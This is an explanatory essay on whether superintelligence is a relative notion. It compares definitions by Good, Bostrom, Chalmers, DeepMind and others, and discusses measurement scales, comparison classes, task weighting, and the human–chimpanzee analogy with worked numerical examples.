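# Is superintelligence a relative notion? Human intellectual progress compared with the evolution of cognition in other species

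## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition of superintelligence, a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom leaves open what it would consist of and whether it would be conscious. He also allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences, which far surpass humans in one field and are of no use outside it. Without that qualifier, the word refers to the general kind. *AI as IA* (2025), a discussion of AI as an aid to human thinking, includes the remark that people typically explain superintelligence by starting from general human intelligence and adding more of the same.

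Humans build bridges, write down laws and have travelled to the Moon, and chimpanzees do none of these things. If a mind is superintelligent because it greatly exceeds the human mind, then a mind that greatly exceeds the chimpanzee's seems to be superintelligent too, at least relative to chimpanzees. Humans would then already be superintelligent, and the word would describe a mind only in comparison with a less capable one. Alternatively, there may be some level of intellect that counts as superintelligent whatever it is compared with.

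Writers disagree even about the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, defends the comparison, arguing that the gap is clear and qualitative even though animal intelligence is not a single quantity. A columnist for ThePrint doubts that ranking species by intelligence makes sense, since nobody can settle whether cats or dogs are more intelligent, and describes an experiment in which chimpanzees weighed stronger against weaker evidence and updated their beliefs. Science Friday's *Are Humans Smarter Than Chimps?* disputes the belief that humans descend from apes in body but not in mind, as if an abrupt leap had produced the human intellect. These positions are partly compatible, because a species can share many abilities with its relatives and still achieve things that they cannot.

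### Three senses of "relative"

The claim that superintelligence is a relative notion can mean that it depends on a comparison class, on a choice of tasks, or on a date. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by a team at Google DeepMind, asks on what tasks a superintelligence is "super" and compared to which humans. It later discusses the date as a difficulty with its own definition.

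A comparison class is the group used to judge whether a graded word such as "tall" applies. A tall jockey may be short for a basketball player, but changing the group changes neither his height nor how it ranks against anyone else's. This kind of relativity is fairly mild, but it still requires choosing a comparison class, because "humans" could refer to many different standards. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard for superintelligence, which must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. A machine could comfortably meet Chalmers's standard without meeting theirs.

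The choice of tasks, and of how much each task counts, can matter more because it can reverse the order. Suppose that one system scores 9 for arithmetic and 3 for social understanding, and another scores 5 and 8. With equal weights, the second system is ahead by 6.5 to 6. If arithmetic counts double, the first is ahead by 7 to 6, though neither system has changed. The weights people favour also shift with experience. Legg and Hutter, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, point out that memory and calculation were once considered defining marks of human intelligence but turned out to be trivial for machines. Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" also depends on what people favour, since the interest is presumably ours. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human baselines confine testing to human-centred tasks, when useful tasks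 exist outside the human domain. It proposes looking at how quickly a system adapts to a new task instead of keeping a list of tasks.

Finally, the meaning of "superintelligence" depends on the date at which human ability is measured, because what humans can do improves with their schools, textbooks and machines. Genewein and colleagues call the human threshold "a moving target", since humans could reach the level of superintelligence on any task by first building a superintelligence and then letting it do the work. To avoid this, they fix the human side of the comparison. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and learning of 2010, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Chalmers instead stipulates that the baseline is current human standards and that people with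 brain implants or technologically extended minds count as artificial. Both approaches give the word a stable meaning, which it lacked without a fixed baseline.

### What kind of scale

Even if everyone agreed on which humans, tasks and year to use, they would still have to settle what the resulting numbers mean. The standard terms come from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), in which the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information.

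An ordinal scale gives only an order. In a race, for example, the winner is first and the runner-up second whether they finish one second or ten minutes apart. Relabeling the first three positions 1, 5 and 90 would lose no information, because the order would stay the same.

On an interval scale, differences are also meaningful. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30. But the zero point is set by convention, so ratios are not meaningful. A day at 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as a day at 10, which is clear in Fahrenheit, where the same temperatures are 68 and 50.

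A ratio scale adds a true zero. Zero metres means no length, and a four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank whether we measure them in metres or feet.

Stevens classed intelligence tests as ordinal scales, noting that they are meant to approximate interval scales and don't need to define zero intelligence. An IQ score is a position within a population, which *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes as percentiles of a normal distribution. A person with an IQ of 140 is therefore not twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 70, and the score has no obvious meaning for a mind outside that population.

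"Twice as intelligent" needs a ratio scale. "Intelligence is accelerating" needs at least an interval scale, because it means that this year's gain was larger than last year's. Suppose we know only that each of three successive machines is more intelligent than the one before. That order fits scores of 1, 2 and 3 (steady progress), 1, 2 and 10 (acceleration), or 1, 9 and 10 (slowdown) equally well.

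The same trouble arises in chess, where the numbers are much better. Elo ratings are designed so that a given gap implies the same expected result between two beginners as between two masters. Suppose that a program gains 200 points every year. A 200-point lead means scoring roughly three points for every one the opponent scores, and these odds multiply as the lead grows. The same expected results can therefore be described as linear growth in the program's rating or as exponential growth in its odds against its original version, which are about 3 to 1 after one year, 10 to 1 after two and 32 to 1 after three.

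The ambiguity is not confined to chess, and it also affects the argument for runaway machine improvement. Chalmers accepts that for any measure of intelligence on which that argument succeeds, there will almost certainly be a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. He therefore admits only measures that match our intuitive ones well enough, which is reasonable but relies heavily on intuition. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) finds it "remarkably unclear" what quantity the equations for such a process should track. He notes that many recent models avoid the problem by tracking how efficiently an AI system uses its computing power, and so describe an explosion of efficiency or labour rather than of intelligence.

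Phrases such as "far beyond" also presuppose a scale on which distances are meaningful. Chalmers, for example, compares two distances when he defines superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. If we can only rank intelligences, we have to show the size of a gap in another way, for instance by pointing to what one side can do and the other cannot.

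Not every statistician accepts Stevens's scheme. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object that its current users ignore both the classical criticisms and several decades of developments in data analysis. Even if they are right, this report needs only the modest point that a claim about intelligence is really about the numbering if a harmless renumbering of the scores reverses it.

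Several research groups are trying to build scales that do more than rank. The scales in *General Scales* are meant to have a true zero, at which a task makes no demand on an ability, although the scoring guides show only ordered cases from 0 to 5. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) tests for a ratio scale more directly, by scoring twelve examinees three times, each time with a different language model as the reference machine. On a true ratio scale, changing the reference should change only the unit, as converting metres to feet does, and should not shift the zero, as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does. The results roughly fit this. Abilities came out about 1.46 times larger under one reference model than under another. With the two weakest examinees left out, the correlations between the sets of scores ran from 0.94 to 0.98, and the data remained compatible with a shared zero, though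 with wide margins. This was a small check and not one of the paper's research questions, but it suggests that a ratio scale is possible for some machine abilities.

Such a scale would still not settle how to combine abilities. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) illustrates that a count of the numbers someone can remember and a level of metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) have no common unit. Combining them into a single figure would still require choosing how much weight to give each.

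### Ability, knowledge and power

People who use the chimpanzee comparison also tend not to distinguish the ability of one brain from the knowledge of a society or from power over the environment. In the literature, "ability" usually means what an individual can learn and work out from a given starting point.

Knowledge is what a society has stored and passes on. Power is what an individual or a group can do to its surroundings, including other species. A student today can use calculus to solve problems that the best mathematicians of antiquity could not, but we don't conclude that the student has a better brain. Likewise, no single person could have achieved the Moon landing alone.

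The three can change separately. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, observes that agriculture, science and computers all paid off without humans gaining any ability to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve the low-level workings of their neural circuits. Knowledge and power grew enormously while the human brain stayed much the same. His working definition of intelligence, "efficient cross-domain optimization", is close to power, since it refers to the capacity to steer the future towards preferred outcomes efficiently and in many fields. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, while a human engineer can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. The definition captures something important about humans, but it does not separate what the engineer's own brain contributes from what the engineer learned through an education that other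 people assembled.

Much of the argument by analogy depends on this separation. A forum post, *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, sets out and then questions the usual reasoning that humans are like chimpanzees but substantially smarter, and that humans control the future of life on Earth, including chimpanzee life. Being smarter led to control by way of knowledge, so one needs to know how much of that control is due to knowledge. Another post, *the super is in the equipment not the intelligence*, makes the more radical claim that "superintelligence" explains nothing, because researchers use the word for the same cognitive architecture with better resources and faster execution.

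The line between individual and society is harder to draw for machines. Genewein and colleagues note that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances working in parallel. We could compare such a system with one person, a company or a whole scientific field, which is again a choice of comparison class. Genewein and colleagues choose large groups of experts, partly to avoid defining what counts as one individual.

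### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the question its practical importance. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one and that an "explosion" would follow. His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human can. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that humans need ever make.

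Good's starting point is well protected against some of the difficulties above. His machine surpasses humans in all intellectual activities, so it ranks above every human however those activities are weighted. The later steps are more exposed, because each machine must be more intelligent than the last when all of them already surpass every human. If "more intelligent" only meant "further ahead of us, on tasks we care about", it might barely distinguish the tenth machine from the ninth. The argument requires the phrase to keep its meaning above the human level, and the word "explosion" requires a scale on which rates are meaningful.

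Chalmers says the argument assumes that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems, but he also offers a way to do without this assumption. He argues it is enough that some specific capacity grows along with the ability to create systems that have it, that we can build systems with more of it than we have, and that it correlates with other capacities we care about. His example is programming ability. This helps Good's side, since someone who thinks "intelligence" is too vague to measure may still accept that one system programs better than another. But the argument still requires comparing systems above the human level, and it remains open whether programming ability brings other capacities with it.

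There are four competing views on this question. The first is that superintelligence is relative to humans, as "tall" is relative to a group, but still meaningful. The second is that intelligence has no single scale, so "far more intelligent" often has no definite meaning. The third is that intelligence can be measured across all possible tasks without mentioning humans. The fourth is that humans have already crossed the only threshold that matters, so later minds could be faster or better equipped but could not understand anything that humans are in principle unable to understand. Two kinds of evidence bear on the dispute. One is how human brains and abilities differ from those of other species. The other is how fast, and by what means, human knowledge has grown while the brain stayed much the same.

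## The view that superintelligence is relative to humans and still meaningful

On the first of the four views, "superintelligent" works much like "supersonic". It applies to any mind that exceeds human performance by more than a certain margin, just as "supersonic" applies to any speed greater than that of sound. "Supersonic" would have no use in a world without sound, but whether something is supersonic is still a matter of fact, not taste.

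The speed of sound varies with air temperature. It is about 1,225 kilometres per hour at sea level and about 1,060 in the cold air eleven kilometres up, so a jet flying at 1,100 kilometres per hour is supersonic at that height but would be subsonic near the ground. Engineers deal with this by stating the conditions. The human benchmark for superintelligence also moves, and stating the conditions of the comparison may be enough there too.

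The comparison with "supersonic" fails on one point. A jet that flies slightly faster than sound is supersonic, but few people would call a machine superintelligent for beating the best human by a tiny amount. "Superintelligent" is more like "tall" in this respect, since a person has to be noticeably above average height to count as tall.

### How graded words get their meaning

In *Vagueness and Grammar* (2007), the linguist Christopher Kennedy gave an influential account of gradable adjectives such as "tall". A gradable adjective assigns each thing a degree on a scale, which for "tall" is height. "Anna is taller than Ben" compares two heights and needs no standard. "Anna is tall" compares her height with a standard set by context, and it is true only if her height stands out in the relevant group. Kennedy contrasts "tall" with words such as "full", whose standard comes from the scale itself.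 A glass is full when it can hold no more, regardless of what other glasses contain.

On the relative view, "superintelligent" belongs with "tall". Cognitive performance takes the place of height, and humans are the comparison class:

performance of the system ≥ human benchmark + margin

Anyone who uses the word "superintelligence" has to choose whose performance the system must exceed, by how much, and on how many tasks. We can call the number of tasks the breadth of the definition.

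Borderline cases will remain after all three choices. A man of 2.05 metres is tall for an adult and a man of 1.55 metres is not, but competent speakers hesitate over some heights in between. A man one millimetre shorter than a tall man also seems to be tall, and repeating this step 500 times leads from 2.05 metres to the conclusion that a man of 1.55 metres is tall. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox and have not agreed on a solution.

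Speakers can still recognise clear cases of people who are tall and people who are not, and they know that if one man is tall, any taller man is too. A meaningless question, such as whether a melody weighs more than a colour, has no clear cases, and further information would not help answer it. "Superintelligent" does have clear cases. A pocket calculator is not superintelligent, and a machine that solved in a week every problem that had defeated every scientific institute would be.

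Many claims about superintelligence are incomplete rather than vague. "This machine far outperforms humans" doesn't specify which humans, just as "Anna is tall", overheard out of context, doesn't specify whom she is being compared with. The speaker can complete the claim by naming the group.

The comparison with "tall" has a weakness: height is a single quantity that everyone measures in the same way, and Kennedy's account presupposes such a scale without supplying one for intelligence. Defenders of the relative view can reply that a system that beats humans on nearly every task ranks above them under any weighting that does not strongly favor the few exceptions. This is a good reason for definitions to include a phrase such as "virtually all".

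### The definitions compared

Good's 1965 definition is the most demanding in breadth because it requires a machine to far surpass every human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Bostrom's definition, which he also used in *Superintelligence* (2014), relaxes "all" to "virtually all domains of interest" and "far surpass" to "greatly exceeds". Bostrom's definition doesn't specify which humans are the benchmark.

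The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, called in 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its statement describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. "All humans" can mean each human separately or everyone working together. A chess program that defeats every living player one after another has beaten all humans in the first sense, but it might still lose to a well-organised team.

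Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" uses the first sense. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rate a system's performance on a task against adults who have the relevant skill, so English writing is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A "Competent" system matches at least the 50th percentile of these adults, an "Expert" system the 90th and an "Exceptional" system the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms 100% of humans. The scheme also separates narrow systems from general ones. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is superhuman but narrow, and only a superhuman general system counts as artificial superintelligence (ASI).

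Percentiles rank a machine against humans but don't measure the size of its lead, so under this definition a machine that barely beats the best human and one that leaves every human far behind both reach the top level. Percentiles also can't be applied to tasks that no human can do, such as communicating with animals, because there are no skilled adults to compare with. Morris and colleagues reason that a system with such an ability would outperform all humans by definition, which is sensible but adds a separate rule to the percentile scale.

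Their scheme leaves open how broad a system's abilities must be. They do not list the tasks, and they hesitate to say what share of them a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, credits the levels with making it harder to shift a single all-or-nothing threshold. But it objects that the step from percentiles to levels needs further specification, and that there is no settled procedure for revising the levels or the tests.

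The *AI Futures Model* (2025), published by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, specifies that an ASI must lead the best humans by a gap "2x greater" than their own lead over the median professional, "at virtually all cognitive tasks". Measuring the gap against the spread among humans makes it possible to define superintelligence without defining a unit of intelligence.

Another way to raise the standard is to compare AI with groups of people instead of individuals. Genewein and colleagues do this with their tens of thousands of experts. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building superintelligence, likewise reserves the word for feats that "no human or even collection of humans can" perform. Its chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?* uses "full AGI" for the combined intelligence of large groups of top experts, while Genewein and colleagues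 use "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median human. Two people who say that superintelligence will come soon after AGI may therefore expect very different jumps in capability. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that humans have only some of the capabilities of a truly general system, so any real AGI would already be superintelligent.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) borrows its name from a scale that ranks civilisations by their use of energy. At its level for superintelligence, a system must beat teams of experts in every family of tasks by a statistically significant margin. For each family, the calculation divides the system's average lead by the uncertainty of that average:

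m = average lead ÷ (standard deviation of the leads ÷ √number of tasks)

A margin m of about 2 or more counts as superhuman. But m measures how sure we can be that the system is ahead and is a poor guide to how far ahead it is, so a statistically significant lead can be small. Suppose a system leads by 1 point on average and its leads have a standard deviation of 10. With 25 tasks, m is 0.5 and the system fails. With 400 tasks, m is 2 and it passes, although its average lead is still 1 point.

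The same definition requires the system's self-improvement to keep accelerating, so a machine that outclassed every team of experts but had stopped improving would not qualify. This makes part of Good's prediction true by definition. It is better to leave open the question of whether superintelligent machines would improve themselves.

*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) calls a system superhuman if it outperforms a representative human player in at least one game and is never outperformed in any other. Human experts must also judge that its strategy is never below average. Apart from the experts' judgement, this definition requires little of a scale, since it only needs to rank performance within each game and not combine results from different games.

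### One system under ten definitions

A worked example makes the differences easier to see. Imagine 100 cognitive tasks, on each of which the median professional scores 100 and the best human scores 140. The gap is 40 points. Twice the gap is 80, so the AI Futures Project's threshold is 140 + 80 = 220. (Some readers take "2x greater" to mean three times as great, which would put the threshold at 260.)

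Suppose also that a large group of experts working together for years scores 210, and that a mouse scores 0. Chalmers's AI+ only has to exceed the most intelligent human. His superintelligence, which he calls AI++, must exceed that human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse, so on these numbers it needs a score of at least 280.

Now imagine a system that scores 200 on 97 of the tasks and only 90 on the other three.

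| Definition | Benchmark | Margin | Breadth | Does the system qualify? | Scale needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Every human | "Far" | All intellectual activities | No, because of three tasks | Order, and distances for "far" |
| Bostrom | Humans, unspecified | "Greatly" | Virtually all domains of interest | Probably | Order, and distances for "greatly" |
| Chalmers, AI+ | Most intelligent human | None | Overall intelligence | Yes, if we average the tasks (196.7) | Order of overall intelligence |
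| Chalmers, AI++ | Most intelligent human | Distance from a mouse to that human | Overall intelligence | No, it needs 280 | Interval |
| Morris and colleagues | Every human | None | Wide range of tasks | Yes | Order |
| Future of Life Institute | All humans | "Significantly" | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Probably, if "all" means each | Order, and distances for "significantly" |
| AI Futures Project | Best humans | Twice the gap from median to best | Virtually all cognitive tasks | No, it needs 220 | Interval |
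| Genewein and colleagues | Large groups of experts | Reliably better, in perhaps a tenth of the time | Virtually all tasks | No, it needs more than 210 | Order, and a measure of time |
| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale* | Teams of experts | Statistically significant | All families of tasks tested | No | Interval, because it averages scores |
| *Exploring the Constraints* | Representative human player | Better at least once | Never worse in any game | No, because of three tasks | Order |

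The system probably meets four of the definitions and fails six, for different reasons. Raising its three weak scores from 90 to 145 would remove the obstacle to meeting Good's definition but would not help it meet the AI Futures Project's. If the other 97 scores rose to 225 instead, the system would meet the AI Futures Project's definition but still not Good's. Two forecasters could therefore agree about every score a future machine will achieve and still give different dates for superintelligence, because they define the word differently. They could settle the disagreement by stating their definitions.

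Definitions that need an interval scale, on which differences are meaningful, have a deeper problem. Suppose the system improves to 230 on nearly every task and so passes the threshold of 220. Another researcher records the same performances on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal ratios. The best human scores 1.4 times as much as the median professional, so two more steps of that size put the threshold at 140 × 1.4 × 1.4, or about 274. The system now falls short, though its performance hasn't changed. The definition gives no reason to prefer one scale to the other.

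Definitions that depend only on how scores are ordered avoid this problem, because renumbering the scores without reordering them doesn't change which systems count as superintelligent. But these definitions can't distinguish a narrow lead from an enormous one. Genewein and colleagues reasonably suggest using a stronger benchmark instead of requiring a margin. Beating a whole research field is much harder than beating one researcher, and checking for it doesn't require measuring the size of the lead.

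### The word without a benchmark

Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, uses the term "superintelligence" without a human benchmark. It requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in most of their documents. For now, the new term has the same statutory meaning as the old one. According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, a legal note on the website Mondaq, that meaning covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. A program that recommends films meets this description, even if its recommendations are poor.

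The order also gives the President's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new statutory definition. Yeni Şafak, in *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'*, reports that the definition is to reflect a "continuously advancing technological frontier". Taken literally, this would define the word relative to the best machines of the day rather than to humans. *What's In A Name?*, a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter dated 2 November 2026, describes the proposal as still to come. It also notes that the order does not say whether the proposal will become public, and that only Congress can change the statute. The President could therefore receive a draft on time, but people outside the government might be unable to confirm it.

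### Does the benchmark move too much?

If the benchmark rises as humans gain tools, a machine could be superintelligent one year and not the next without having changed. Defenders of the relative view can answer by stating the conditions of the comparison, including its date, just as engineers state the conditions when they give the speed of sound.

Those conditions include which tools the humans may use. Morris and colleagues leave this open and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. Their example is the safety of self-driving cars. A driver without any modern safety aids would be a poor benchmark, because the realistic alternative is a human driver who has some.

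Even with a stated date, the AI Futures Project's definition can make superintelligence easier to reach when humans improve. Suppose that new tools help weaker professionals more than strong ones, so that the median score rises from 100 to 130 and the best from 140 to 150. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 20, and the threshold, which is the best score plus twice the gap, falls from 220 to 190. A machine that scores 200 on every task would fail before the change and pass after it. To avoid this, we would have to fix both the benchmark and the size of the gap at a stated date.

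Genewein and colleagues considered a definition that needs no date. A system would be superintelligent if it performed virtually as well alone as it did with a large group of humans. As humans acquired better tools, the test would automatically include those tools. They decided against this definition partly because it might set a much higher bar, since humans who can use AI may go on adding something for a long time. They also worried that it would lead people to overlook that, even if humans could add no cognitive work, someone would still have to use the system to produce things that humans find worthwhile.

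Different purposes may call for different versions of the definition. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a review of terms in the field, distinguishes technological, sociotechnical and regulatory purposes for defining terms. A regulator needs a threshold that a company can check in advance, which favours a comparison with humans at a fixed date. An economist who wants to know whether people can still compete with machines needs to compare the machines with people as they are now, including the tools they use.

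### Which humans?

Whether we compare a system with one person, the best person or all of humanity matters a lot because humans vary so much. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* offers the impression that, on most tasks, people range from those who cannot do the task at all to world champions. "Better than a human" can therefore describe almost any level of performance.

A comment in the forum discussion *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* cites figures from a 1960s psychology paper on how many trials it takes to learn to pick the odd one out of a series of objects. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138. The commenter concluded that the gap among humans is comparable to the gap between the weakest humans and monkeys.

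This is roughly right if we count trials, since the gaps are 622 and 710. If we compare ratios instead, the human range is much larger than the gap between children and monkeys, because the children needed 5.5 times as many trials as the best humans, while the monkeys needed only 1.9 times as many as the children. We can't infer how wide the human range is in general from one old study of one task, and young children are an unusual choice for its lower end. But the figures show that whether something is "far beyond the best human" depends on the measure, even when nobody disputes the data.

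They also show that a margin can be impossible to reach. If, for illustration, we apply the AI Futures Project's rule with the children in place of the median professional, a superintelligence would have to learn the task in 1,244 fewer trials than the best humans, who needed only 138. If we use ratios instead of differences, it would have to learn the task in four or five trials, which is demanding but possible. The same problem arises with an exam that has a maximum mark. If the median candidate scores 60% and the best scores 90%, a superintelligence would have to score 150%. A definition with a numerical margin has to leave out such tasks or measure them differently, for example by speed.

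None of this makes the relative view incoherent, but "human level" covers a range of performance, not a single point. A machine might take a long time to go from matching the median professional to matching the best one, and longer still to surpass the best organised group. Anyone who reports that a machine has exceeded human performance should therefore specify which people or groups it outperformed.

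### How much is "virtually all"?

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that a definition with the phrase "virtually all cognitive tasks" is useless unless it specifies what "virtually" means. The reader compared the phrase to "almost the speed of light" in a prediction about when spaceships will reach that speed. The energy required rises without limit as a ship approaches the speed of light, so reaching 99% of it is much harder than reaching 98%.

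The reader objected to a phrase in the project's definition of a machine that matches top experts, and the same phrase appears in its definition of superintelligence. The objection is valid for forecasting. If the last few tasks are the hardest to automate, automating 99% of tasks could take years longer than automating 95%, and a forecast is hard to check without a stated threshold.

The definition still has some use. It clearly excludes a machine that beats the best humans on 30% of tasks and clearly includes one that beats them on 99.9%. Whether the missing tasks matter depends on what they are. A system that could do everything except judge wine would worry a government as much as one without exceptions, but a system that could do everything except plan more than an hour ahead would be far less capable than its percentage suggests. A useful definition should therefore also name the tasks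 a system must pass to qualify.

### Are humans superintelligent compared with chimpanzees?

On the relative view, a superintelligence would compare to humans roughly as humans compare to chimpanzees. Some people see this as a reason to reject the view, since it seems to make superintelligence commonplace. Its defenders can accept that consequence and still hold that the term is meaningful, just as "tall" is meaningful even though a skyscraper is tall compared with a house and short compared with a mountain.

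Those who accept this need not call humans superintelligent without qualification. In the definitions above, the human benchmark is part of the meaning of the word, so humans as they are now cannot exceed it, just as sound cannot be supersonic. Humans and a superintelligence would both be far ahead of some other group, but whether humans are far enough ahead of another species depends on the definition. If chimpanzees outperformed humans on a single cognitive task, humans would fail Good's standard with chimpanzees as the benchmark, though they might easily pass Bostrom's.

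A more serious worry is that the relative view does not explain why the human level should matter. The speed of sound matters to engineers because shock waves form and drag rises sharply when an aircraft reaches it. If nothing comparable happened at the human level, "superintelligent" would be as precise as "supersonic" but much less interesting.

A comparison with humans may still be meaningful for two reasons. First, humans have to live with these machines, so they have a practical interest in how the machines compare with them. Second, something may change near the human level, because machines could then take over the work of designing machines. The AI Futures Project has a separate milestone for this point, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", which can automate all research and development on AI software. Its benchmark is a small group of specialists doing the tasks of one profession. If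 this is the threshold that matters, a machine could cross it and still fall well short of superintelligence as Good or Bostrom defined it. The project describes its translation from skill at AI research to general ability as very rough.

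## The view that intelligence has no single scale

The second of the four views holds that minds have many separate abilities that don't add up to one quantity. Asking which of two minds is more intelligent is then often like asking whether a swimmer or a weightlifter is the better athlete. On this view, skill at AI research can't be translated into a level of general ability, because general ability doesn't have levels.

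The writer Kevin Kelly makes a popular version of the argument in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017). He argues that people picture intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end, a genius at the loud end and room above for machines. If they were right, we could rank animals as different as a parrot, an octopus, a horse and a gorilla by intelligence, but nobody has evidence of such a ranking. Kelly writes that a squirrel can remember the exact location of several thousand acorns for years, which is far beyond any human. He cites no source for this, but a pocket calculator also outperforms people at one task without being more intelligent overall. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

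That conclusion goes further than the argument. Even if intelligence has many dimensions, one mind could exceed another in all of them. People may disagree about whether a long, flat suitcase is bigger than a short, deep one, but a suitcase that is longer, wider and deeper than another is clearly bigger. Kelly therefore also has to claim, as he does, that no single machine will outperform humans at everything they do. That prediction could be false however many dimensions intelligence has. He supports it with the engineering maxim that nothing can be optimal in every respect. The maxim is sound when resources are fixed, but a machine with far more memory and energy than a brain could be suboptimal in every field and still outperform humans in all of them.

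### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they call an intelligence more general the wider its range of goals and environments. To express intelligence as one number, we would have to divide cognition into types of task, decide how much each type counts, measure performance on each and combine the results. They argue that any way of doing this would be arbitrary. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another, about equally plausible, would give a very different figure. The disagreement matters most when the two models also rank systems differently.

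Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that humans are a good standard of generality. We cannot detect electrical fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea. They call human-like thinking "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability in some areas with errors that few humans would make.

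Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is the adversarial image, a photograph altered so slightly that people see no difference, but which an image-recognition program misclassifies. They cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that humans cannot see. Critics took the errors as proof that such programs understand nothing, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody infers from this that they lack general intelligence. So a system's general intelligence can't be judged from one absurd mistake or one excellent test result.

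Desmond and Haslam suggest in *What is intelligent life?* that a single scale of intelligence seems natural because it works well enough for people. Children acquire skilled tool use, planning, counting and an understanding of other minds as they grow up, so someone who has one of these skills probably has the others. The inference fails for a sea otter, which uses tools but may be unable to count. California ground squirrels chew discarded rattlesnake skin and rub it on their fur to disguise their scent, which looks clever, but they also freeze in front of oncoming cars. Desmond and Haslam conclude that intelligence is primarily a synonym for humanness. Their examples support a weaker conclusion, that one ability is poor evidence for another in other species.

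### When weights matter and when they don't

The following example shows how far the objection reaches. Three agents take tests of mathematics, navigation and negotiation, each marked out of 100.

| Agent | Mathematics | Navigation | Negotiation | Average, equal weights | Average, mathematics counting for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 67.5 |
| B | 50 | 70 | 75 | 65 | 61.25 |
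| C | 92 | 71 | 80 | 81 | 83.75 |

Whether A is more intelligent than B depends on how much weight each test gets. With equal weights, B is ahead of A. If mathematics counts for half and navigation and negotiation for a quarter each, A is ahead. As long as navigation and negotiation count equally, the order changes when mathematics counts for more than about 41%. A university might choose a weight above that and a delivery company one below it, and neither would be mistaken.

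C, however, beats both of the others on every test, so it comes out ahead whatever positive weights we choose. One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. Dominance depends only on how the agents rank on each task, not on how large the gap is, so C dominates B even though it leads by only one point in navigation.

Complete dominance, in which one agent outperforms another on every task, is rare between well-matched agents. If each agent had an equal chance of winning each task and the results were independent, one of them would win all the tasks in a set of three a quarter of the time, but in a set of twenty only about once in 524,000 comparisons. Dominance between real minds is likely only if one is much more capable than the other or if abilities tend to rise and fall together.

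Most definitions of superintelligence require slightly less than dominance. The imaginary system in the comparison of definitions above scored 200 on 97 tasks and 90 on three, while the best human scored 140 on all of them. The human would come out ahead only if those three tasks carried more than about 55% of the total weight, and few people would defend such weights. A definition that requires superiority in virtually all domains therefore largely avoids the weighting problem.

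We can apply the same test to systems that are superior only in part. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) illustrates two hypothetical machines with diagrams of twenty domains. A "savant" exceeds humans in two domains, and a superintelligence exceeds them in all but three. If every lead and every deficit is the same size, the savant ranks above humans only if its two strong domains carry more than half the weight, and the superintelligence ranks below them only if its three weak domains do, so both rankings are fairly secure. Now suppose a machine is ahead in eleven domains and behind in nine. With equal weights, its strong domains carry 55% of the total. Moving slightly more than five percentage points of weight from its strong domains to its weak ones would reverse the result, so a claim that such a machine is "smarter than humans" mostly reflects the choice of weights.

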